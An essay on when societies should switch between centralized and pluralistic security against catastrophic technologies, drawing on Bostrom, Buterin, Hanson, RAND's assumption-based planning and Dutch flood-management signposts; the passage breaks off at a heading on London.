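# Signposts and Triggers for Switching Between Centralized and Pluralistic Security

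## The two security arrangements and what would make one better than the other

Some technologies would let a few people, or even one, kill a very large number of others. Proposals for protecting a society that has such technologies fall into two families. *Centralized security* means protection by one authority, or a tight coalition, that can monitor and stop dangerous acts everywhere. An extreme form would be a world government with inspectors in every laboratory. *Pluralistic security* means protection by many independent actors, who rely on their own defenses, mutual checks and their ability to recover. For example, cities might filter their indoor air, test their own sewage for new diseases and each be able to produce a vaccine.

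Which arrangement is safer depends on facts nobody knows yet, above all whether attack or defense will have the advantage as technology advances. Governments have to act before they know, so they need to decide what to watch and what they would have to see before switching from one arrangement to the other.

### Mixed forms

Few people defend either arrangement in its pure form. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out in *d/acc* (2025), his essay on defensive technology, that central control comes in degrees. The most familiar mixture is a central ban or monopoly on one technology in an otherwise plural world. For example, anyone may study nuclear physics, but a small group of states fairly tightly controls the material needed for a bomb. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests treating part of biology similarly,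 with a few closely watched companies making DNA to order and nobody else owning the machines.

Another mixture is a central power that normally goes unused. In Buterin's version for AI, makers of industrial-scale AI hardware would fit it with a chip that shuts it down unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all sign off every week. The signatures would cover every device or none, so the bodies could not favor one country's machines over another's. By withholding them, the bodies could cut the world's computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Buterin would use this only if rules on legal liability proved too weak, and he would exempt consumer laptops.

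Central power can also be divided among several parties. Bostrom mentions surveillance systems that run only when several independent parties consent. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning monitoring that is very strongly guaranteed to catch catastrophic acts and leave people at least as free as they are today. He does not claim to know how. Great powers may have no central authority over them and rely only on restraint on both sides. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war over advanced AI.

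A switch will therefore usually mean putting a single technology under central control, or releasing it from that control, rather than replacing one whole system with the other.

### Attack against defense

The *offense-defense balance* is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Encryption has long favored defense because scrambling a message takes almost no computation, while reading it without the key takes vastly more. Nuclear missiles favor offense because an attacker can counter an expensive interceptor by adding another missile.

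When defense is strong, most attacks fail or do limited damage, so a society doesn't need to know who is planning what. Many defenders then do better than one because they know their own surroundings, try different methods, and one defender's mistake doesn't endanger the rest. When offense is strong, an attack that gets started usually succeeds, so safety depends on preventing attacks from starting. Somebody must then be able to see and intervene everywhere, because an attack could start in any place left unwatched.

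A toy model shows where the two arrangements cross. Suppose that $N$ attempts at a catastrophe occur each year and that each has a chance $p$ of getting through the defenses. Pluralistic security fails in a given year with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which is close to $Np$ while that number is small. Now add a central authority. It stops a share $c$ of the attempts beforehand, but it also has a yearly chance $r$ of causing an equally bad catastrophe itself, through tyranny or blunder. As long as the risks are small, the authority makes people safer only if

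$$N\,p\,c > r.$$

The attacks it prevents have to outweigh the danger it brings.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and the authority stops 99.9 percent of them but has a 2 percent chance each year of turning catastrophic itself. These figures stay fixed while $p$, the chance that an attempt would get past ordinary defenses, changes. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the plural world's risk of catastrophe is about 1 percent a year and the centralized world's is about 2 percent. If $p$ is 1 in 20, the plural world is almost certain to suffer a catastrophe within the year, while the centralized world's risk is still only about 2.5 percent.

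The model is crude. It treats attempts as independent, although attackers copy one another. It counts all catastrophes as equal, although a society can recover from some and not from others. It also assumes that local defenses don't weaken after a center takes over. Still, it shows that which arrangement is better depends not only on the offense-defense balance but also on the number of attackers and on how competent and trustworthy the center is.

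Buterin argues that decentralized, democratic and liberal societies thrive where defense is easy, as in Switzerland and Zomia, the historically near-stateless highlands of Southeast Asia. Where defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. If he is right, a plural world that lets offense get far ahead of defense will be centralized by conquest, so even committed pluralists have a reason to monitor the balance between the two.

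### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper is the best-known statement of why a center might become necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

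The semi-anarchic default condition describes the present world order and has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests conflict. Human motives also vary widely. Many actors pursue their own interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

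He distinguishes four ways in which such a world could come to grief.

| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | What could stabilize the world, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups can bring it about | Extremely effective preventive policing, in every country |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use devastating weapons | Global governance |
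| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up | Global governance, in some cases with stronger policing |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden flaw, and careful people set off a disaster by accident | More caution by the first users, provided that reckless ones do not follow |

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how destructive it is as well as how easy it is to use. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If the same team could instead make a disease that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization would last only a few years.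 Anyone measuring the danger therefore has to track both how destructive one success would be and how many people could achieve it.

He thinks two capacities would together stabilize most of these situations. *Preventive policing* is a state's ability to stop, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a gravely illegal act. His extreme example is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. *Global governance* is the ability to solve the gravest coordination problems between states, even when some of them badly want to defect. Under the hypothesis, one sufficiently dominant superpower could provide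 this without a world parliament.

Policing and global governance cannot replace each other. If one country declines to police a pandemic weapon, everyone is exposed, so policing also requires global governance. Better domestic surveillance does little to stop governments that want to strike first. Bostrom suspects it could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on states with strong control over their own populations.

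Bostrom claims to have found one considerable reason to develop the two capacities, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also warns that nobody could build such systems at short notice. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He grants that the capacities have serious downsides but says almost nothing about them, and he reaches no overall verdict for or against world surveillance.

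### The case for a monopoly

Others go further than Bostrom and argue that if at least one future weapon is cheap, devastating and impossible to defend against, the only option is to keep it from spreading. Threats of retaliation can restrain a handful of states, but they become less effective as more actors own the weapon, because sooner or later one owner will not care about retaliation. Preventing the spread takes an authority with a decisive advantage over everyone it has to restrain. That authority also has to act early, because enforcement becomes more intrusive and less effective as the technology gets cheaper.

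The argument holds if even one weapon cannot be defended against, however good the defenses against other weapons are. Even where some defense is possible, defending may take more resources than attacking, because defenders have to cover every route while an attacker can concentrate on the least protected one.

The reasoning is sound if the weapon really is impossible to defend against, but that premise is a prediction about every defense anyone might later invent. The argument also assumes that a monopoly is still attainable. Once thousands of people have a technology, an authority that tries to monopolize it may create the burdens of control while providing little of the protection.

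### The case for many defenders

Buterin argues that people can change the offense-defense balance. His program, "d/acc" (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), calls for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Among those, it favors the ones that do not give more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters have already slowed transmission everywhere. Pocket testers receive a software update for the new virus within a day or so, and any modern medical facility can expect open instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if infected, and the outbreak dies away in two months with no one in charge of the response. The scenario is a useful specification of what pluralistic security would have to deliver.

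His second reason for avoiding a center is that the center is often a source of risk. But the objection he found most compelling is that superintelligent AI may be only a few years off, too soon for defenses to mature. His switch for the world's AI hardware is a response to that objection, so even the leading advocate of decentralized defense would, if pressed, keep a central instrument in reserve.

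The economist Robin Hanson challenges the evidence that guns, germs, computers and other technologies let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. In a 2018 reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series with such a trend for any of these harms. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Hanson also distrusts drawing policy conclusions from extreme scenarios, because an imaginative person can invent ones that call for less government as easily as ones that call for more. He thinks it may be very hard to weigh the two kinds against each other.

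His demand for data is fair, and a decision to switch would need exactly that sort of measurement. But it is weaker as a rebuttal, because Bostrom fears a sudden break, and a flat trend is poor evidence against one. A chart of the most powerful bombs up to 1944 would have shown no sign of the atomic bomb in 1945.

A newer group of pluralists argues that control may not be possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI models to keep improving quickly and highly capable ones to remain widely available. If so, keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them will not be enough. They want a broad portfolio of defenses centered on societal resilience, which they call the most neglected part of the portfolio today. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already observed that many approaches to AI risk focus on changing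 how developers build and release dangerous capabilities, and proposed a cycle of adaptation to make society more resilient. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the argument to national advantage: if damaging AI incidents persist, a country's gains from AI depend on how much remains after losses from accidents and misuse.

Markets may not pay for resilience, though. *Preparing for Launch*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, accepts the common criticism that licensing schemes for AI amount to "brittle, top-down control", but warns that private incentives to prevent misuse could be much weaker than the risks to the public warrant. Pluralistic security can therefore fail through underinvestment, even when good defenses exist.

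A more basic limit is that resilience suits harms a society can absorb repeatedly, such as computer break-ins or local outbreaks, because defenders learn from each one. It offers much less against a weapon whose first use kills billions. Advocates of a monopoly usually have that weapon in mind, while advocates of resilience are usually thinking of break-ins, so part of their disagreement is about which threats are coming. They also disagree about whether the worst weapons will be cheap and whether defenders could ever catch up with them.

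### Vulnerability as a matter of degree

Bostrom's wording makes the hypothesis sound either true or false. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) thinks it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is, and he compares three dates. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He judges that in 2026 bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources. This is an expert essayist's reading of history and no substitute for the data series that Hanson wanted, but it treats vulnerability as a quantity that changes over time, which people can try to track.

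A society's vulnerability depends on its institutions as well as its inventions. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which Americans manage by making their surroundings safe rather than by making matches safe. They use building materials, alarms, inspections and fire codes, and as of 2014 they were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. The arrangement is mostly pluralistic, with some central rule-making and a lot of monitoring. A flame that is a nuisance in a modern office would be a catastrophe in a city of dry timber, so a list of dangerous technologies is not enough to judge how vulnerable a society is.

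Nielsen's earlier notes explain why the uncertainty may last. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilization-ending capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up even under present institutions, and he sees a continuum between the two. People can't use an ordinary test to find out where on it they live, because the claims concern every technology that anyone might ever develop. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain under a thin protective coat. Fire is unknown there and seems absurd, and all the inhabitants' records suggest that their world is safe. Then they learn enough chemistry to start a fire, and it consumes everything. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations for this example.

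### Choosing provisionally

Committing permanently to either arrangement now is a gamble, because nobody knows whether offense or defense will turn out to be easier. If defense is easy, a permanent central authority would take away people's freedom, and perhaps a good deal of their safety, for no benefit, and they might have no way to get rid of it. Permanent pluralism ends in devastation if offense is easy. Even a correct choice can go out of date. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening when somebody finds an easy route to mass destruction and closing when protection against it becomes affordable.

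The alternative is to choose provisionally and decide in advance what would change the choice. In planning, a *signpost* is an observable quantity or event that people track to see whether an assumption still holds. A *trigger* is the value of a signpost, or of several in combination, at which a stated action is due. For example, a family living beside a river uses a post that shows the water's height as their signpost. Before any flood, they agree to drive to a relative's house on the hill when the water reaches a red line on the post, which is their trigger. They painted the line well below the level at which the road floods because packing the car takes an hour.

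No published plan appears to set signposts and triggers for choosing between centralized and pluralistic security, so using them here means adapting tools that planners built for other problems. Buterin's hardware switch comes closest. It has a stated action and a condition of sorts, "warning signs" that AI systems are starting to risk catastrophic damage. But it lacks a quantity that all three signing bodies would monitor and a threshold they had agreed on beforehand.

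## Finding the assumptions that each arrangement depends on

A government can find signposts more quickly by asking what must be true for its current arrangement to work than by trying to list everything that might go wrong in the world, because that list would never end. This is the idea behind *assumption-based planning*, which James Dewar and other RAND researchers began developing for the US Army in 1987. The Army was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extending present trends into a most likely future. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) accept that approach when the most likely future has, say, at least an even chance of happening, but no single future was that likely after the Soviet bloc collapsed.

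### The five steps

Planners begin by listing assumptions. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organization's operations or plans. Planners include assumptions that nobody doubts, because judgments that people treat as facts can do the most damage when they turn out wrong. The best place to find assumptions is in the plan's choices. For example, an army's decision to stress attack over defense must rest on some belief about future wars, whereas its promise to train excellent soldiers reveals little because any army would want to do that.

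Next, planners pick out the assumptions that are both *load-bearing* and *vulnerable*. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change in the plan. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. The Army assumed it would fight alongside other nations and had spent heavily to prepare for that, but the assumption was not load-bearing because the Army would have operated in much the same way alone.

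To find events that might make an assumption false, the team asked 16 experts at RAND to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army's job had become. One question was whether the United Nations now had enough military power to enforce sanctions. The questions showed which changes the experts thought might matter. The team had found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan and took four of them through the remaining steps.

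The third step is to choose signposts, which should be hard to misread and hard to fake. A rival's public test of a weapon that defeats precision missiles would be a much clearer signpost than a single UN peacekeeping mission, which would not show that the UN was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a numerical example: planners should revise the assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

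The last two steps produce actions to take now. A *shaping action* is meant to control whether the assumption fails, and a *hedging action* prepares for its failure. Repairing an unreliable car is shaping, and arranging to borrow another one is hedging.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same title as the earlier report, illustrates all five steps with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes, among other things, that the guest is free, the evening is dry and the car works. The morning's weather forecast is a signpost, phoning ahead for a patio table is a shaping action, and asking a neighbor in advance about borrowing a car is a hedge.

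In his military example, from 1987, the team noticed that a proposed Army doctrine depended on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable but not certain, and the Army changed the doctrine to address the importance of keeping that lead.

In the 1993 report, Dewar and colleagues applied the later steps to a similar assumption, that American long-range weapons would be effective. Their signposts were tests, deployments and sales of technology that could defeat precision guidance and stealth. The main shaping action was to spend enough on research into such countermeasures and ways around them. A rival might still reveal the technology for the first time in battle, as happened with anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, and they saw this as a reason to start hedging immediately.

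Hedging takes the most work because planners have to imagine, in some detail, a world where the assumption has already failed. Shell, for example, was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners imagined a reforming Soviet Union selling cheap gas to Europe. They watched for leaders who might make this happen, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and hedged by working to cut the platform's cost.

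### What each arrangement takes for granted

The eight assumptions that follow and every entry in the table are adapted from the method of Dewar and colleagues, who did not apply it to pluralistic or centralized security.

The inequality $Npc > r$ helps identify the assumptions behind each arrangement. Pluralistic security works only if $N$, the number of attempts a year, and $p$, the chance that each gets through, both stay small. It therefore depends on the assumptions that few actors can cause mass casualties and that defense can keep pace with attack at a bearable cost.

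Pluralistic security also depends on two assumptions that the formula leaves out. First, failures must be survivable, because pluralists expect some attacks to succeed and rely on recovering from them. Second, defenses must reach even the most weakly protected places. The average $p$ can be low while a few places have hardly any protection. An attacker can target those places, and a disease that takes hold there can spread everywhere else.

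Centralized security needs a high $c$, the share of attempts that the center stops beforehand. In the invented case where $p$ is 1 in 20 and the center has a 2 percent chance of turning catastrophic each year, a drop in $c$ from 99.9 to 99 percent raises the total yearly risk from about 2.5 percent to about 7 percent. So the center must detect nearly all dangerous acts. It must also have no rival outside its reach, because $c$ is close to zero wherever its inspectors cannot go.

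The remaining two assumptions concern $r$, the center's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The center must stay accountable, or $r$ will grow. People must also be able to dismantle the center, because the risk accumulates for as long as it exists. With the same invented 2 percent a year, a center that lasts 50 years has about a 64 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, even if the weapon that justified it became harmless after ten years.

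| Assumption | What would break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic: defense keeps pace at a bearable cost | A cheap kind of attack that only very expensive defenses can stop | Cost of stopping an attack compared with the cost of making one | Fund defensive research early | Draft the law and train the staff for central control of that one technology |
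| Pluralistic: few actors can cause mass casualties | Tools that replace rare skills or equipment | Estimated number of groups with the skills, money and materials | Have suppliers check who is buying the scarcest materials | Prepare standby powers to take over supply of those materials |
| Pluralistic: failures stay survivable | Harm that spreads faster than people can contain it | Size of the worst incidents and near misses, and time to recover | Divide networks and supply chains so that one failure stays local | Store food, medicine and spare parts in many places |
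| Pluralistic: defenses reach the weakest | Rich places protect themselves and poor ones cannot | Share of people protected in the worst-served tenth of districts | Pay for defenses where coverage is lowest | Keep mobile teams that can protect an exposed district within days |
| Centralized: the center detects nearly all dangerous acts | Dangerous work that fits in an ordinary home or hides in ordinary business | Share of planted test cases that inspectors miss | Allow the technology at only a few sites | Keep local defenses funded and staffed |
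| Centralized: the center stays accountable | Officials use its powers against critics, or for purposes outside its mandate | Refused audits, ignored court orders and unauthorized searches | Require several independent parties to approve each use of its powers | Keep copies of its records with bodies it does not control |
| Centralized: no rival lies outside its reach | A capable state leaves, or builds a secret program | Number of capable states that refuse inspection | Give members benefits that they would lose by leaving | Agree on crisis hotlines and mutual limits with states outside |
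| Centralized: people can undo it | The center gains control of the army, money or communications needed to remove it | Results of regular trials in which one region runs its own security | Set an expiry date that only a fresh vote can extend | Train and equip people outside the center to take over its essential work |

The signposts in the table are candidates, and several would be hard to measure. The last two columns would also vary by country.

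### Choosing among the actions

Many hedges for one arrangement are parts of the other. A plural society hedges by preparing standby central powers (Buterin's switch for AI hardware would be an example), while a centralized society keeps local defenders practiced. A government that hedges seriously will therefore end up with a mixed system, whichever arrangement it prefers.

Some hedges are safer to adopt early than others. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts the capabilities governments would need in an AI emergency and classes one as "no-regret" if it helps without backfiring. Cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of medicine probably pass that test under both arrangements. A standby surveillance network does not, because the people in charge could misuse it before any attack occurs.

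*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a strategy made up largely of hedges. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that its leaders keep as many options as possible however the technology develops. The strategy doesn't depend on winning a race to advanced AI or on slowing one down.

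A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues give the example of meeting a wild animal, where standing your ground may prevent an attack but backing away to get a head start may invite one. Cities that expect a standby authority to rescue them may stop paying for their own defenses, so the hedge helps break the assumption it was meant to cover. In a centralized world, a state might keep a weapons laboratory in case the center collapses, and other states could reasonably see it as the start of a rival. Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners may sometimes have to prepare a hedge in secret or wait until the shaping action is clearly failing. Secrecy is a poor choice here because a hidden plan for emergency surveillance would make the eventual center less accountable from the start.

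Under their timing rule, an action can wait if a signpost will give enough warning to complete it, or if people could still complete it soon enough after the assumption failed. Otherwise, planners should consider acting now. The warning needed depends on lead time, the main concern of a related method called adaptive policy pathways.

By that rule, two rows of the table need attention first. If failures stop being survivable, the first clear evidence may be a disaster that leaves nobody able to build a center. If people can no longer undo the center, they also lose the main remedy for its other failures. Stores of food and medicine therefore have to be in place before the disaster, and people need a way to dismantle a center before they build one.

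### Weaknesses of the method

Assumption-based planning tests a plan that already exists. Dewar writes in the last chapter of *Assumption-Based Planning* that the method "is not useful for planning from scratch", partly because it deliberately leaves out the future in which no assumption breaks. When Dewar and colleagues applied it to an incomplete plan, an Army list of desirable new equipment drawn up with no limit on cost, they got only vague, general assumptions. The list contained no hard choices to examine because the Army hadn't yet had to give up one thing for another.

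This is a serious difficulty for both security arrangements. Bostrom's surveillance system and Buterin's well-defended world are sketches, without a budget that would force a choice between, for example, air filters and vaccine factories. The eight assumptions are broad because the arrangements are only sketched. A real plan would depend on more specific assumptions, perhaps that two factories can supply every city with filters.

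A second weakness is that planners can miss unstated assumptions. Dewar recommends showing the list to people who did not help make the plan, since they may notice assumptions that the planners find too obvious to mention. He also warns that a plan can create new assumptions. A company that answers a competitor by building an unusual factory may depend on stable interest rates without realizing it. Similarly, a new central authority might depend on local defenders continuing their work after losing their funding and best staff to it.

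The most important unstated assumption in the table may be that the world will change slowly enough for someone to notice and respond. Every signpost relies on it. If Bostrom is right that a single discovery could suddenly make mass destruction easy, the signposts could look normal until it was too late. They would still be useful for slower changes, but only hedges already in place would help against such a discovery.

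The method also treats assumptions one at a time. Dewar and colleagues chose this because $M$ assumptions can fail in $2^M - 1$ combinations, which is 255 for eight assumptions. They allow exceptions for combinations that clearly matter, and in pluralistic security the number of attempts and their chance of success form one. In the invented case where the plural world's risk is about 1 percent a year, a tenfold increase in either raises the risk to a little under 10 percent, while a tenfold increase in both raises it to about 63 percent. The same technology could easily worsen both, for example by making an attack cheaper and harder to stop, so planners should examine those two assumptions together as well as separately.

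The method also doesn't supply the probability that an assumption will fail. Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking assumptions by importance multiplied by probability when the list gets too long, but planners have to estimate the probability themselves. They warn against cutting the list early, noting that the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once seemed unlikely enough to drop. Keeping an unlikely failure on a watch list takes little effort, but centralizing a country's security because of one could do serious harm, so the list alone cannot justify a switch.

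In *Supporting the Assessment of Assumptions in Command and Control*, a Swedish Defence University paper, Rydmark proposes a partial remedy. Military staffs would rate how bad an assumption's failure would be and how likely it seems, then add a third rating for how much they know about it. Two assumptions might both get a 10 percent chance of failing, one based on years of records and the other on a guess. The third rating would keep decision-makers from treating the two estimates alike, although Rydmark had not yet tested the technique.

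The method also does not fit half of the table well. Iley and Bil, in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions*, point out that Dewar aimed it at assumptions about what the future holds, rather than at hopes for how the plan will perform. "Few actors can cause mass casualties" is an assumption about the future, but "The center stays accountable" is largely a hope that the center will work as designed. The five steps can still organize the question of whether it will, but answering that question takes auditors and courts as well as forecasters.

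### Evidence that it prevents surprises

Dewar thinks the method is most useful in very uncertain times, when planners have to make more assumptions and are more likely to overlook a dangerous one. By 2002, he writes, four US military services had used it, along with at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company.

Another strength is that it ties each action to a particular assumption. A plan for a single worst case lumps all the threats together, so when one recedes, nobody can tell which measures to drop. This matters a good deal for centralized security, because an authority built to counter danger in general will always have a reason to keep all its powers. If each power is tied to a named assumption, the authority can give some of them back when the danger passes.

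The evidence that the method prevents surprises is thin. Dewar concedes that surprises that never happened are difficult to count, and offers cases instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be assuming the economic boom would continue. The planner agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar judges that the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised. There was no surprise to prevent in the long-range weapons case, because the American lead held.

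Dewar and colleagues had already written that nothing in the short term can prove a planning method works, and that watching one plan over time proves little without a competing plan for comparison. They proposed a more modest test, whether planners find the method useful, and judged that it passed. But planners can find a method useful even if it doesn't improve their plans. Newer related methods also lack evidence that they improve plans. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) describes a process in which independent critics attack the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy before its board approves it, and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested this process in real boardrooms or compared it with ordinary audits.

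The closest thing to experimental evidence is about what people do after an assumption has failed. Rydmark describes a 2011 study by Brehmer and Thunholm in which military staffs did not replan in time, even after receiving information that the assumptions behind their plans no longer held. An earlier study by Riese and colleagues found much the same. There were signs that identifying crucial assumptions and early warnings of their failure could help, but Rydmark calls those results limited and uncertain.

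## How lead time decides when a trigger must fire

How far a signpost can move before someone has to act depends on *lead time*, the time between deciding on a new arrangement and having it work. A government that needs ten years to negotiate a treaty and train inspectors has to decide ten years before its present defenses stop being good enough.

Flood planners face the same problem, since a large sea defense can take decades to build and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a method for this problem called *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners have so far used it mostly to manage floods and water supply, and the security examples that follow adapt it.

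### Actions with a limited life

Assumption-based planning protects one basic plan against surprises. A pathways plan sets out alternative sequences of actions, and planners switch between them as conditions change. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) assumes that any action may sooner or later stop meeting its objective. For example, a dike built for half a meter of sea-level rise is adequate until the sea rises more than that. An arrangement's *tipping point* is the condition beyond which it no longer meets its objective. Planners can often state this condition exactly, even when its date is uncertain by decades.

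Good news can also create an "opportunity tipping point", where an action becomes worth taking because, for example, its benefits now exceed its costs. A much cheaper way of making vaccines might give a centralized society the opportunity to hand work back to local defenders.

Planners draw the sequences in the style of a subway map. Each action is a line that runs forward in time until its tipping point, where people have to switch to another action. Some lines run to the edge of the map and others end after a few years. The map also shows which early choices close off later ones.

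The most useful points on the map are the *decision nodes*. A decision node is the latest moment at which people can start the next action and still have it working before the tipping point. Planners find it by counting backwards:

$$\text{decision node} = \text{date of the tipping point} - \text{lead time}.$$

Suppose a city's dikes will stop being adequate in 2060, a storm barrier would take 25 years to build, and widening the river would take 10. The city must choose the barrier by 2035, but it can choose to widen the river as late as 2050. If it has done nothing by 2040, it can still widen the river, but it can no longer build a barrier in time.

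Lead time also depends on earlier actions. It is shorter when an action builds on the previous one, and longer when people first have to clear away earlier work. For example, inspectors could take control of a technology sooner if suppliers already kept records of who had bought the equipment.

A government can decide late and accept a period in which it fails to meet its objective. That might be a reasonable gamble if the risk is ankle-deep flooding in one district, but it is a poor one if a weapon could kill billions of people during that period.

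### Signposts for causes and for results

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish *environment signposts*, which track outside conditions, from *performance signposts*, which track how well the arrangement meets its objectives. Sea level is an environment signpost for flood risk, and flood damage is a performance signpost.

Environment signposts usually move earlier than performance signposts and with less random variation, because they are closer to the source of the change. Flood damage, a performance signpost, also depends on where people built houses and whether a storm arrived at high tide. But damage is more convincing to the people who have to pay for a new dike, because dikes exist to prevent it. For security, an environment signpost would be the price of a machine that makes dangerous work easier, and a performance signpost would be the number of people attackers harm each year.

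Haasnoot and colleagues propose five criteria for a good signpost:

- It is measurable, so people can observe both the signpost and its critical value.
- It is timely, leaving long enough to prepare and carry out the response.
- It is reliable, with few false or missed alarms.
- It is convincing to the people who must act, because they trust its source and it fits what else they know.
- It has a connection to an institution, so that the result reaches somebody who can make the decision.

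A single signpost will rarely meet all five. A mass-casualty attack would be easy to measure and would convince nearly everyone, but would come too late. A forecast of attackers' costs ten years from now would come early, but officials might reasonably decline to reorganize a country because of it.

They therefore recommend several signposts with different strengths. A signal is stronger when the signposts agree, provided analysts allow for overlap in their sources. Three indexes that all rely on the same company's incident reports, for example, are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

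### How the Dutch chose their signposts

The Delta Programme is the Netherlands' national plan for flood protection and a sufficient supply of fresh water. Haasnoot and colleagues describe the five steps the programme followed to design its monitoring.

The planners began with the key decisions and assumptions in the existing plan. In the near term the country would raise dikes, widen rivers, add pumps to a large dam and put more sand on its beaches. Later it might change how the Rhine's water divides between its branches, or raise the level of a major lake. One assumption was that the Rhine could bring at most 18,000 cubic meters of water a second into the country, because a larger flow would flood Germany first. Higher dikes in Germany could make that assumption false even if the climate did not change.

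Next they asked which developments could make one of those decisions necessary or one of the assumptions false. To avoid thinking only about water, they also considered the economy, new knowledge and public preferences. They looked for each development's causes and its effects on the water system and on people.

The third step was to find something to measure for each development. For sea-level rise they chose projections for the Dutch coast, and added the measured global average because it should show a change sooner. They also decided to count storm barrier closures and the alarms that warn of a possible closure. Alarms are more frequent, so a trend in them is likely to appear earlier.

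They then tested whether some of the signposts would give a reliable signal in time. Analysts generated many artificial weather records, some for the present climate and others for a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100, and looked for the date at which the two became statistically distinguishable. The results were:

| Signpost | When a signal is likely in the warming scenario | What it could prompt |
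|---|---|---|
| Yearly maximum shortfall of rain, a measure of drought | About 2025 to 2035 in half of the artificial records | A new look at water supply, such as larger inlets |
| Average summer flow of the river | About 2035 to 2045 | More water storage |
| Sea level | On average between 2018 and 2035 | Further flood protection |

Planners worry about the most extreme floods and droughts, but these are so rare that a change in their frequency takes a long time to show. They therefore track average summer flow, which changes sooner and, in the climate scenario, falls as winter peaks rise. Relying on such a proxy is riskier in security, because a rise in small attacks need not mean that a catastrophic one is more likely, whereas physics links low river flows to high ones.

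Finally, the planners chose a combination of signposts and separated the necessary ones from those that only help explain the others. Some of the people they consulted saw little need for this, because the programme already used scenarios and updated its plans every six years.

The dates in the table show that even a good signpost can come too late when the response has a long lead time. If officials wait for the river signal, expected between 2035 and 2045, before starting a project that takes 20 to 30 years, the project will be ready between 2055 and 2075. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that people may sometimes have to act on a weak signal, or before any signal, when the work is slow and being late would have severe consequences. Weak signals are also enough to justify research. An early warning about faster sea-level rise led the Delta Programme to study the consequences but not to change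 the schedule.

The Dutch case is better evidence about choosing signposts than about setting triggers, because the programme treated an observed trend as its signal and had not fixed threshold values. In 2018 the programme was still a year away from applying the full system, so the paper contains no case in which a trigger fired and a government built something in response.

### How London changed its schedule

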